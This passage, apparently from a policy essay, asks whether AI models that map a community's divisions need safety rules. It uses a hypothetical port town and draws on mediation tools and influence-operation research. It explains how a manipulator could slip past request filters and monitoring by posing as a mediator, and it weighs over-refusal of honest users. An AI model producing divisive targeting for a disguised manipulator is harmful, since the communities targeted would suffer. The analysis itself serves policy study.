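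| Rule | Would it catch the analyst's request? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's manipulation level | No | The model informs the analyst, and no resident's beliefs change in interactions with it |
| EU code of practice | Not directly | A developer assesses the risks of a whole model, and might or might not count research for someone else's campaign |
| OpenAI's governance framework | Only if monitoring picks it up | The client is running an influence operation, but the request looks like ordinary consulting |
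| OpenAI's limits on political use | Only if the analyst reveals the purpose | The limits apply to campaigning and lobbying |

The limits on political use could easily stop the wrong person. An honest campaigner who explains that the report is for the next council election might be refused, while the consultant who gives no reason might not. Monitoring would be more likely to catch the deception if the client carelessly used the same account to write the leaflets, because a series of messages from an invented chapel group would be suspicious and a question about council politics would not. If people write the leaflets themselves, the model's developer never sees the deception.

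A test before release wouldn't detect the request either, since it measures what a model can do and not who is using it. It could only show the developer that such reports had become accurate enough to be worth buying, so the developer could decide whether to watch for them.

### Whether the gap matters

The analyst's report shows that a harmful use can slip past all these rules, but not that the use is dangerous enough to need its own rule. Safety frameworks deliberately leave out most of what models can do. OpenAI starts from the premise that only a limited number of capabilities could create new risks of severe harm. Every extra category also takes up the time of experts who could be testing whether models can help with biological weapons.

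Anyone who wants a new category therefore has to show that reports like the analyst's would make severe harm more likely. In Vellmouth, the client might bring down a council alliance and win a lease that most of the north bank opposes. That would do real harm to the town, but it would fall far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Most of the influence operations that developers have disclosed also reached few real people.

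A developer could add that other models will answer the same question. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk from a release is acceptable. If a freely downloadable model can already map Vellmouth, restricting one company's chatbot would achieve little. This is a reasonable argument against restrictions but a weaker one against testing, because without tests nobody knows which models can map a community's fault lines.

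The claim that the ability is harmless has the same problem. Very few people have looked for severe harm from better maps of divisions, so the lack of evidence for it is only mildly reassuring. Outsiders also have little chance to check the companies' judgement. The GovAI review of *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the laboratory for not specifying when it would involve outside experts or what information it would give them.

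One compromise under OpenAI's own rules would be to add mapping divisions to its research categories, which would commit the company to measuring the ability without obliging it to restrict anyone's access. Research categories cover abilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria for a tracked category. OpenAI promises to study how the harm might come about, develop better tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. The list includes nuclear and radiological weapons but not persuasion or mapping divisions.

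The company will soon have a chance to do so. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the Preparedness Framework would change to reflect what future models can do, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting had already begun. The announcement deals mainly with cyberattacks and keeping models under control, and does not mention persuasion or influence operations. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December 2026. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a site that tracks companies' terms, lists only formatting and editorial changes to OpenAI's governance framework in September.

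## The case from conflict mediation, and whether the two uses can be told apart

Mediators study a community's divisions as closely as people who want to widen them do. This is the basis of the third view, that restricting AI models' ability to map those divisions could do more harm than good. The strength of this view depends on how similar a mediator's map is to a manipulator's, and on whether a developer can help mediators without also helping manipulators.

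### Dividers and connectors

Mediators use conflict analysis to study the parties, grievances and shared interests in a dispute. One well-known method comes from aid work. In *Do No Harm* (1999), Mary B. Anderson documented how well-meant aid projects had made conflicts worse. CDA, the organisation behind that research, later published an introduction also titled *Do No Harm* (2018). It defines dividers as factors that create division or tension, and connectors as factors that pull groups together or help them coexist.

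CDA's *The Do No Harm Handbook* (2004) sets out seven steps for an aid agency:

1. Work out which of a society's many conflicts could turn violent, and set the rest aside.
2. List the dividers, and separate old injustices from recent quarrels that leaders may have stirred up.
3. List the connectors, such as markets, shared memories and clubs, along with the people and institutions that keep the peace, such as elders, teachers, clergy and courts.
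4. Go through the details of the aid project, including who receives help, who works on it and who made those choices.
5. Ask how each detail affects the dividers and connectors.
6. Think of other ways to do whatever makes things worse.
7. Check the new plan for side effects.

A mediator with no aid to distribute needs only the first three steps, which produce a map of divisions and a list of connectors. CDA tells users to ask how they know that each divider divides people, and to update the analysis regularly because the most important issues change over time.

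The details of a conflict matter more than whether something is labeled a divider or a connector. CDA describes a dispute between farmers who lived along a river and herders who brought cattle there to drink. Participants at a workshop listed the river as both a divider and a connector. The cattle trampled crops on the way to the water, but farmers and herders also met on the banks to gossip and trade. Digging water points for the herders elsewhere would have stopped the trampling but also ended the meetings. The participants preferred to negotiate paths to the river.

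Suppose the argument over Sunday ferries in Vellmouth escalates. Someone breaks a chapel's windows, and chapelgoers stop using the dockside shops. The council hires a mediator, while the client who wants a private lease of the port hires a manipulator. The mediator and the manipulator would want to know the same five things.

| On the map | Mediator's use | Manipulator's use |
|---|---|---|
| Dock families and chapels disagree about Sunday ferries | Get them talking before the council votes | Force an early vote |
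| The chapels would leave the Harbour List first | Visit the chapels first | Send them the first leaflets |
| The chapels object mainly to sailings during morning services | Propose an afternoon ferry | Keep afternoon ferries out of the debate |
| Both groups crew the lifeboat | Hold the talks at the lifeboat station | Spread a rumour that splits the crew |
| Both groups trust the retired harbour master | Ask her to chair the talks | Discredit her |

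The two uses overlap more than the words "dividers" and "connectors" suggest, because a manipulator can treat a list of connectors as a list of targets. The main difference is how much each person needs to know. The mediator has to know why the chapels object before proposing an afternoon ferry, but the manipulator could do a lot of damage knowing only that they object. The mediator will also show the map to both groups and ask them to correct it.

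Vague advice is a poor substitute for this knowledge. GSDRC, a research service on governance and development, summarises a 2009 paper by Goddard that advises peace workers to build on existing connectors, because creating new ones can raise tensions. A model that refused to discuss Vellmouth's groups and suggested a friendship festival would be recommending a new connector, which Goddard warns against.

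### How Polis finds agreement and disagreement

Polis is an open-source website for large public consultations. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on statements by others. The software places people who vote alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then looks for two to five groups (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021, *Polis*). It does not use the text of the statements, so it works in any language.

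Polis then estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with each statement:

P = (1 + the group's agree votes) ÷ (2 + all the group's votes)

Suppose Polis has found Vellmouth's three groups and 98 people from each have voted. If 84 of the 98 dock family members agree with Sunday ferries, Polis estimates that group's agreement as 85 ÷ 100, or 0.85. With no votes, the estimate is one half. To score a statement for consensus, Polis multiplies the estimates for all the groups.

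| Statement | Dock families | Chapels | Commuters | Average | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the port in public ownership | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Allow ferries on Sundays | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| No ferries during morning services | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

Public ownership would win a referendum by two to one, but it scores badly because one group dislikes it. The rule about morning services scores far higher.

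The same votes also show what sets a group apart. Polis measures this by dividing the probability that a group's members vote a certain way by the probability that everyone else does. If nobody passes, the estimated probability of voting against Sunday ferries is 0.90 for chapelgoers and about 0.30 for everyone else, so chapelgoers are about three times as likely to object. A mediator and a manipulator could use different parts of the same report.

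In 2015 the organisers of vTaiwan, a public consultation process in Taiwan, used Polis to discuss whether and how to regulate Uber. After filtering, Small and colleagues had votes from 1,238 people on 98 statements. Participants formed two groups, for and against Uber, but both wanted fair regulation and liability insurance. Responses depended heavily on wording. The anti-Uber group tended to reject the claim that taxi drivers had bad manners, but did not dispute that taxi services could improve. Anyone who wanted to keep the groups apart would have learned from these votes which wording to use. A later vTaiwan report, on regulating AI, found five opinion groups and listed divisive statements alongside points of consensus, according to *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025).

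However, a Polis report doesn't fully map a community's wedge issues, because it records whether people agree with a statement but not how much they care about it. In Vellmouth, it could show that the chapels oppose Sunday ferries without showing that they would leave the Harbour List over them. Small and colleagues planned to let participants mark statements as important, which would help mediators but would also make the report more like a list of wedge issues.

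Language models make these reports much faster to produce. Polis analysts used to spend dozens of hours on each consultation. In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) gave Claude the statements and votes from a 2018 consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. About 2,000 of the town's 65,000 residents had taken part. The researchers asked for the main points of consensus and divergence between two groups of voters, and Claude supplied both in a single answer. It found agreement on issues such as traffic and infrastructure, and disagreement mostly on social and political issues.

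Small and colleagues also found that when they asked Claude to vote on the statements itself, its votes were closer to one group's than to the other's, which is awkward for a mediator meant to be neutral. They warned that because Polis gives more weight to subjects that attract many similar statements, people could exploit it to entrench wedge issues and suppress new ideas. A manipulator could therefore distort the mediator's map as well as copy it.

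Bowling Green and the surrounding county held a much larger consultation in 2025. Nearly 8,000 residents contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). An AI tool from Jigsaw, a Google unit, sorted the results into 12 topics and 70 subtopics. Jigsaw's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* advertises useful findings "in minutes rather than months". County planners then analyzed the votes themselves and identified key agreements and disagreements, especially about land use, according to the Warren County Planning Commission's *Summer 2026 Newsletter* (2026).

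So at least one American county has mapped its own divisions as an ordinary part of planning. A developer that treated every such map as hazardous would refuse work that local governments now do openly. But the residents of Warren County chose to give their opinions, whereas a stranger can get a map of Vellmouth from a model without asking anyone who lives there.

### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, writes statements that people with different views can accept. Its name comes from Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who argued that people can reach agreement through free and rational discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with groups of about five people:

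1. Each person privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the winning statements.
5. The participants rank these and criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms included.

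Tessler and colleagues ran experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator and preferred the machine's 56% of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a cash incentive, so the result does not show that the machine does better than professionals. Writing a statement is also just a small part of mediation.

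The discussions also brought people closer together. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group that splits 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average after people used the machine, but did not change when they only read each other's opinions. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average but had a weight of 36% in the revised statements. In a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions, but did not shift on Brexit, one of the most entrenched issues.

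Someone could probably reverse the design by using the model that predicts each person's ranking to help pick the draft that divides a group most evenly, instead of the one the group likes best. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that designers can change the voting rule to amplify minority voices, which shows how easily the same system can serve other aims. They did not test a version that picks divisive drafts.

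But the Habermas Machine needs no prior information about a community. It works from what the participants write, as Polis works from their votes. This weakens the mediators' case a little, because a developer could stop a model from producing its own judgements about Vellmouth and still let it summarise opinions that Vellmouth's residents had supplied. A mediator would lose the model's briefing before the first meeting but could still use its help during the meeting.

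*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can report a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement. On either view, a useful mediator must be able to describe disagreements honestly.

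### How models talk about real conflicts

Mediators also need a model that will not inflame the dispute it describes. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (Kryshtal, 2026) tested nine model configurations from four developers on 90 short conversations about conflicts. An automated judge, which Kryshtal checked against the opinions of peacebuilding professionals, scored each conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 7 or more meant a professional would consider the output harmful, for instance because the model had repeated an ethnic slur as a neutral term or treated a proven atrocity as a matter of opinion.

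Failure rates ranged from 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for xAI's Grok-4. They rose sharply when users pressed for "both sides" or a neutral analysis in cases where neutrality would mislead. Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each failed 20% of the basic scenarios but 87% of those with this pressure. These comparisons rest on about 15 conversations per condition, all in English, so the exact figures are imprecise. The size of the increase is still worrying, because a mediator is very likely to ask for both sides.

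Models can improve quickly on this test. OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini failed 40% of the conversations, and its successor failed 6%. But Kryshtal measured how carefully models talk about a conflict, not whether they understand it. A model could avoid every slur and still wrongly tell a mediator that Vellmouth's chapels care most about dogs on the beach.

### Project Camelot and the Human Terrain System

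Long before chatbots existed, social scientists argued about research that could serve both peace and control. In 1964 the US Army began planning Project Camelot, a study of what causes rebellions and what governments could do to prevent them. The Special Operations Research Office, an Army-funded centre at American University in Washington, expected to spend up to $6 million on it. The planners wanted to "predict and influence politically significant aspects of social change" in developing countries. Some of the academics who joined hoped to steer the Army towards social reform and away from force.

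In 1965 an anthropologist sounded out colleagues in Chile about a research project without telling them that the US Army was paying for it. Johan Galtung, a Norwegian peace researcher teaching in Santiago, had turned down an invitation to take part, and he shared what he knew with Chilean academics. The news caused an outcry in Chile, and the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, cancelled the project that July. Galtung objected to the Army's role as sponsor and to research that would help one country intervene in others, but not to the study of conflict and its causes, which was his own career.

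The Army returned to the idea four decades later. From 2007 its Human Terrain System placed social scientists with combat brigades in Afghanistan and Iraq, where they advised commanders on local groups, leaders and grievances. Supporters argued that officers who understood a district would use less force there. The executive board of the American Anthropological Association opposed the programme in October 2007, warning that people in a war zone might not feel free to refuse an interview and that commanders could use the answers to select targets. The programme had cost more than $700 million by the time it ended in 2014, and there was no good evidence on whether it had saved lives.

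Critics in both disputes focused on who was paying, whether the people under study had agreed to take part, and who would control the findings, rather than on whether the knowledge itself was harmful. These questions are harder to raise when someone uses a model. Chileans found out about Camelot because the researchers needed their help, but someone who maps Vellmouth with a chatbot does not need to contact anyone in the town.

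### What a request reveals

A developer could try to tell mediators and manipulators apart by what they ask. That would catch someone who asks for the best day to start a rumour about the lifeboat crew, but not a manipulator who asks only for a map of the community's fault lines, since a mediator might use the same words.

*An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of how well Anthropic's models distinguish harmful requests about elections from legitimate ones. The test used 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to generate election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material or resources to encourage civic participation. A model responded correctly if it refused a harmful request or helped with a legitimate one. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, or about one mistake in 600.

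These scores show that a model can refuse election misinformation without refusing ordinary campaign work. But in Anthropic's examples, the harmful and legitimate requests are for different tasks, such as false voting information and a campaign speech, so a model can tell them apart by the task. The examples do not include questions about what divides a community, where harmful and legitimate users would request the same task for different purposes. The test also covers only elections, so it provides little evidence of how a model would handle questions about a land dispute between villages or a split in a trade union.

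Giving the model the same question twice, once on behalf of a mediator and once on behalf of a manipulator, would not solve the problem. No model could get both right unless the researcher added clues in the rest of the conversation. Anthropic does something like this in a separate test, in which simulated users pursue an influence operation step by step. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%, both lower than on the single requests. But even these conversations imitate recognisable tactics such as fake personas and fabricated content, and an analyst who stopped after the research stage might use none of them.

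### Limits on the answer

If a request does not reveal enough about the user's purpose, a developer could control what the answer contains. The model might always describe common ground alongside divisions, and a test could score both. For Vellmouth, it would mention that both northern groups want a public port, crew the lifeboat and would probably accept a rule about morning services. Honest users would get a better answer, and some might notice a compromise they had not looked for. The requirement is a sensible default, but it does not separate the two uses, because a manipulator could ignore the common ground or use it to choose what to attack. It should also not lead the model to invent agreement, given Goddard's warning about artificial connectors.

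A model could also describe groups but decline to name individuals. This would protect the harbour master from a smear campaign and make the map less useful for recruitment or harassment. But it would also hinder mediators. CDA tells them to look for the elders, clergy and other trusted figures who help to keep the peace, and a mediator from outside may not know who they are. In a village of 12 families, describing each group comes close to naming people anyway. The rule also wouldn't hide a wedge issue, since the manipulator in Vellmouth can exploit the dispute over Sunday ferries without knowing the name of any chapelgoer.

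A stricter limit would let models name groups and describe their disagreements but not judge which issue would split an alliance. This would remove most of the danger, but also the warning about what could go wrong next, which a mediator needs most in an emergency. A peacekeeper with a week to prevent a riot has little use for an unranked list of ten disagreements.

### Who is asking

Checking identity looks more promising, because a developer could give fuller answers to organisations it had vetted. A United Nations agency or a well-known peacebuilding charity could easily pass such a check, but many of the best mediators could not. The elders, teachers and clergy on CDA's list often have no website, registration or letter of reference, even though they have standing in their communities. Vetted access would therefore favour large international organisations over the people who live with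 the conflict.

Posing as a mediator is easy. Anyone can claim to work for a peace charity, and a determined operator can register one. The people behind the Malaysian platform called it a tool against disinformation. Even genuine credentials don't show how the results will be used. Project Camelot was based at a university, and the Human Terrain System employed qualified social scientists. An identity check would have cleared both, but critics objected to what their sponsor might do with the results.

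### What people do with the map

Manipulators eventually have to act, and Anthropic looks for signs of that with automated classifiers and a team of investigators. The mediators' methods suggest another sign, whether the people on the map can see it. A manipulator depends on the chapels not knowing that someone has singled them out, whereas Polis can show participants their opinion groups while they are still voting, and the Habermas Machine returns each draft to the people whose opinions went into it.

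A developer could build this difference into its products by offering the most detailed analysis only inside a consultation tool, where residents supply the opinions and receive the same report as the organiser. The client who wants to split the Harbour List would have little use for such a tool, because the whole town would read the report. This design probably separates the two uses better than wording or credentials do, and it answers part of the anthropologists' objection about consent. It does not suit mediators who need to understand a conflict before they dare to contact anyone in it, and in a dictatorship or a war zone a published map could put people in danger.

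### The cost of refusing

The developer must still decide how often to refuse people who ask for a map in an ordinary chat. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people ask and 100 of them mean harm. A filter refuses 90 of those 100, but it also refuses 5% of the 9,900 honest users, or 495 people. That is 5.5 honest users refused for each manipulator stopped. The filter is worth using if the average manipulator would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as the average honest user would do good.

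If the manipulators then learn to write like mediators, the filter will refuse them at the same 5% rate as everyone else. It will stop five manipulators and turn away 495 honest people, or 99 for each manipulator stopped. Those five can reword the question and try again. Manipulators have more reason to persist than a reporter or a volunteer mediator, so over time a filter like this could mostly stop honest people.

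The mediators' argument also has a weakness. Models add little to what locals already know, and that includes a mediator who grew up in Vellmouth. The mediators who would gain most are outsiders, and so are the most worrying manipulators. Anyone who argues that models tell manipulators nothing new must therefore explain why mediators would be worse off without the models. The Habermas Machine experiments come closest to measuring the benefit to mediators, but they tested how well a model drafts a statement, not how well it briefs an outsider on a community.

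Mediators need more from a model than manipulators do, including reasons, compromises and trusted go-betweens, so a blanket refusal would probably hinder each mediator more than each manipulator. There are also likely to be far more mediators. Refusing 99 honest people to stop one manipulator could still be right if he would otherwise start a massacre, but not if a better map would only have saved him a week of reading.

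## Whether knowing a community's divisions better does more damage

An accurate map of Vellmouth's divisions harms the town only if the manipulator uses it to choose a better issue, writes a message about that issue that people believe, gets the message in front of the dock families and chapels, and changes what they think or do. Researchers have studied messages, reach and changes of opinion in some detail, but no published study appears to have tested whether a better choice of issue does more damage.

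### What the Internet Research Agency's posts changed

Two teams looked for effects of the Internet Research Agency's posts on American Twitter users. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, used a survey that asked 1,239 Republicans and Democrats the same questions in October and November 2017. The researchers used a list of 4,256 Agency accounts from Twitter to identify who had interacted with one. They compared 44 people who first interacted with an Agency account between the two surveys with 1,106 who never had. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of six outcomes, which covered feelings about the other party, political views and the political accounts people followed.

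Because 44 people is a small group, the team also tracked answers to a single question about ideology from early 2016 to early 2018. This raised the number of exposed people to 213, and the team still found no effect. The people who interacted with Agency accounts tended to follow politics closely and hear mostly from their own side. Even among them, Agency accounts made up about 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

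The second study, *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), covers the 2016 election itself. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed 1,496 people during the campaign and collected the posts that would have appeared in their feeds. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four Agency posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. But 1% of respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70% of the exposure. Strong Republicans were exposed to about nine times as many Agency posts as Democrats or independents.

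Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions, their sense of how far apart the candidates were, or their votes. They estimated that exposure changed Donald Trump's vote by −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

These results make it unlikely that the Agency's tweets greatly changed the people who saw them. For 17 of 18 measures of attitudes and perceived polarisation, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. Both studies are also observational, and neither covers Facebook or Instagram. A working paper described in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds* found that users whom the Agency's bots had contacted changed how often they tweeted and in what tone, but it reports this as a correlation. Eady and colleagues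 suggest that the campaign may have done the most damage by convincing Americans that it had worked, which weakened their trust in elections.

Neither team could compare a well-informed Agency with a badly informed one. The lack of an effect might mean that good maps do not help, that the Agency's map was poor, or that its posts mostly reached people who already agreed with them. The evidence best supports the last explanation.

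Neither study looked closely at divisions within a party, where a wedge issue would do its damage. One of Eady and colleagues' measures came closest to testing a wedge issue. It counted Clinton supporters who switched to Trump, chose a third party or stayed at home, and it also showed no link with exposure. But strong Republicans had the heaviest exposure, so this was a weak test of whether the Agency could split Clinton's coalition.

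### Changing the subject

A wedge issue can break an alliance without changing anyone's opinion. The Harbour List survives because nobody has made it choose between its two groups, so a manipulator may only need to get the town talking about ferries. A survey of attitudes would miss this. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether the Agency made some issues more prominent.

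Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill of Clemson University have measured an effect of this kind. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) is an interview with them about their study of Storm-1516, a Russian campaign that plants invented stories. Warren and Linvill followed 11 stories about luxury purchases supposedly made by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. Each story contained a word that people had rarely used about him, such as "Cartier", so they could count the posts on X that contained both his name and that word. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8% of all posts about Zelenskyy.

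That is a large share for an invented story. But the researchers chose well-documented stories, which may have favoured the ones that spread. A rumour about a world-famous president is also very different from a dispute in a port of 30,000 people. And the study covers only conversation, so it does not show that anyone abandoned an ally.

### Whether tailored messages work better

A map might also help a manipulator write different messages for different groups. Several experiments have tested whether this works better than sending everyone the same good message, and most found little or no benefit.

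In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts tested political messages written by GPT-4. Some people read a message tailored to their own politics and demographics, some read one tailored to the wrong attributes, and some read the best untailored message. All three kinds persuaded people, but on average the accurately tailored messages did no better than the best untailored one. Argyle and colleagues found something similar in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). Their AI-written messages moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and neither tailoring nor a conversation with the AI clearly improved on one generic message.

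In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found a small benefit from matching political advertisements to people's personalities. They estimated that matching would win over about 2,490 more people in every 100,000, which could matter in a close election. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), Carrella, Simchon and colleagues found that the benefit persisted despite a pop-up warning. But the 2,490 figure is based on people's ratings of how persuasive an advertisement seemed, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a review of this research, cautions that such ratings may not match changes in attitude or behaviour. It calls the evidence on tailoring mixed, since GPT-4 has also beaten human debaters when given their demographics.

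The benefit of targeting messages may depend on the issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Tappin and colleagues. In that experiment, both targeted and randomly chosen messages changed opinions about a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, but only targeted messages clearly changed opinions about an immigration policy.

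These experiments weaken the case that a map helps much with wording. They provide less evidence on whether it helps with choosing an issue, because the researchers chose the issue before anyone wrote a message. In Vellmouth, tailoring the wording would mean writing one leaflet about port ownership for the chapels and another for the dock families. The map's main value to a manipulator is in showing that ferries would be a better subject than port ownership.

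### Persuasive chatbots

AI models have become very good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in almost 19,000 conversations. The models shifted opinions on British policy issues by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, although the debaters had picked the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The models also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

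The advantage seems to come from how much information a model can supply. It averaged 294 words per reply, written almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The models did not need to know which issue would split the participants' communities.

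People in such experiments have agreed to a political conversation, but Velez and colleagues tested persuasion on people who had not. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot that, for eight weeks, quietly argued against some users' views on a universal basic income whenever the subject was relevant. The chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no vote, those effects would be about 1 point and 21 points.

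Four in ten people assigned to the quiet version never received the message, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard its arguments more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. An effect of 0.034 would have been far too small for Eady and colleagues to rule out in their study of the Agency.

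Like Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, these studies measure persuasion, not division. Velez and colleagues' chatbot argued against what each person already believed, which would probably bring a divided town closer together. A manipulator would instead reinforce what each person already believed. Suppose the dock families and the chapels are equal in number, and secret leaflets raise support for Sunday ferries from 85% to 88% among the dock families and lower it from 10% to 7% among the chapels. Average support would stay at 47.5%, so a study of average opinion would show no effect, even though the gap between the groups would grow from 75 points to 81.

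### Reaching an audience

Most of the operations that AI companies have exposed reached almost no one. Anthropic described nine in September 2026 and rated eight of them on the six-category Breakout Scale, placing one in the first category, three in the second, three in the third and one in the fourth. In four of the operations, the operators' knowledge of their audience had little to do with the result.

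| Target | Operator's knowledge of the audience | Means of distribution | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Probably a local operator, with messages already chosen | Fake accounts and paid influencers on one platform | One |
| Malaysia | Census, electoral and voter data on all 222 constituencies | About 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Rural Bangladesh | Operator based in a rural district | Videos on several platforms | Three |
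| Central African Republic | Russian-speaking operator in the capital | Daily FM radio, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

The Malaysian platform had the most detailed data, but its content never spread beyond its own network. The operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station. Owning a channel is not enough for a higher rating, however, since an Iranian opposition group in exile had satellite television and radio and Anthropic still put its operation in the second category. Anthropic also stopped several operations before they could build an audience. The scale measures how far content spreads, not its effect on a community.

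OpenAI exposed a similar case in August. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Jessica Brandt describes how a Russia-linked group used ChatGPT to promote a research institute that listed experts who had never heard of it. The group built an elaborate front, but most of its posts got few views. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of the third category.

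Such cases suggest that distribution is the bottleneck, and that better maps will help operators little until they can find an audience. DiResta (2026) is more cautious in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*. She accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether such campaigns sway public opinion.

A better map of a community's divisions still helps a manipulator who has trouble reaching people, but it helps less, because the plan's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose a manipulator in Vellmouth has a 30% chance of picking the right issue, a 50% chance of writing a convincing message, a 5% chance of reaching enough people and a 20% chance that those people then abandon the Harbour List. The plan has a 0.15% chance of working. A perfect map would make picking the right issue certain and raise the plan's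 chance to 0.5%, a gain of 0.35 percentage points. If the manipulator owned the local radio station and had a 50% chance of reaching enough people, the same map would add 3.5 points.

Better maps of a community's divisions are therefore most useful to outsiders who already have an audience there, such as a foreign state broadcaster that reaches a region it does not understand.

Some operations do find large audiences. Storm-1516 pays influencers to place its stories in communities that want to believe them, and US Vice President JD Vance repeated one of the stories, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Chatbots may also help operations reach more people. Brandt reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false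 claims from a Russia-linked video about a Senate candidate shortly before the US midterm elections in November.

Storm-1516's method also suggests that the steps in the chain are not independent. An operator who knows which community is eager to hear a story can let its members spread it. A good map might therefore make distribution, the bottleneck, easier as well as improve the choice of issue, though nobody has measured by how much.

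### Houston and Myanmar

Two cases show that online manipulation can affect what people do, even where surveys might detect no change in what they think.

In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency used two of its Facebook pages to announce opposing rallies at the same time outside an Islamic centre in Houston. One page posed as a group of Texan patriots and the other as a Muslim organisation. Small crowds came to both rallies and shouted at each other across the street. Richard Burr, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that promoting the two events had cost about $200.

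The people who came probably held strong views already, so a study of changed opinions would have found no change. But the Agency did not need a detailed map of Houston, because anyone who read American newspapers could have named the fault line, and both pages already had hundreds of thousands of followers. The Agency's contribution was to bring two hostile groups to the same place. A better map might have helped it find a more volatile place, but the case provides no evidence of that.

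Events in Myanmar were far worse. In 2018, a fact-finding mission set up by the UN Human Rights Council reported on the army's attacks on the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. It considered 10,000 deaths a conservative estimate, and more than 700,000 people had fled to Bangladesh. The mission found that Facebook had been a useful tool for spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. It did not establish how much of the violence the posts had caused, but it called for an independent investigation of this.

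The New York Times reported later that year that Myanmar's military had secretly run many of the Facebook pages involved. In 2017, the military spread warnings to both Buddhists and Muslims that the other group was about to attack. These rumours could work by frightening people on both sides of an existing fault line, without persuading them of any argument.

Myanmar is strong evidence that exploiting a fault line can contribute to mass killing, but weak evidence that better knowledge of fault lines would lead to more killing. The army had known about this one for decades and would have learned almost nothing new from a language model. It also had soldiers as well as Facebook pages. The more relevant danger is an outsider who can reach people and wants to harm them but does not know what they fear, and neither Houston nor Myanmar is an example of that.

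### Why studies of opinion would miss rare violence

A few people are enough to carry out an attack. Suppose a campaign makes one in 10,000 residents of Vellmouth, a town of 30,000, willing to attack a chapel. Those three people could burn it down, but a survey of 1,500 residents would have only a 14% chance of including any of them. Even if it did, the average response would hardly change.

Counting riots would be more direct than measuring opinions, but it would require an enormous study, and no such data exist. Suppose one town in 1,000 has a riot in an ordinary year, and manipulation doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would have to follow about 23,500 manipulated towns and the same number of unmanipulated ones for a year.

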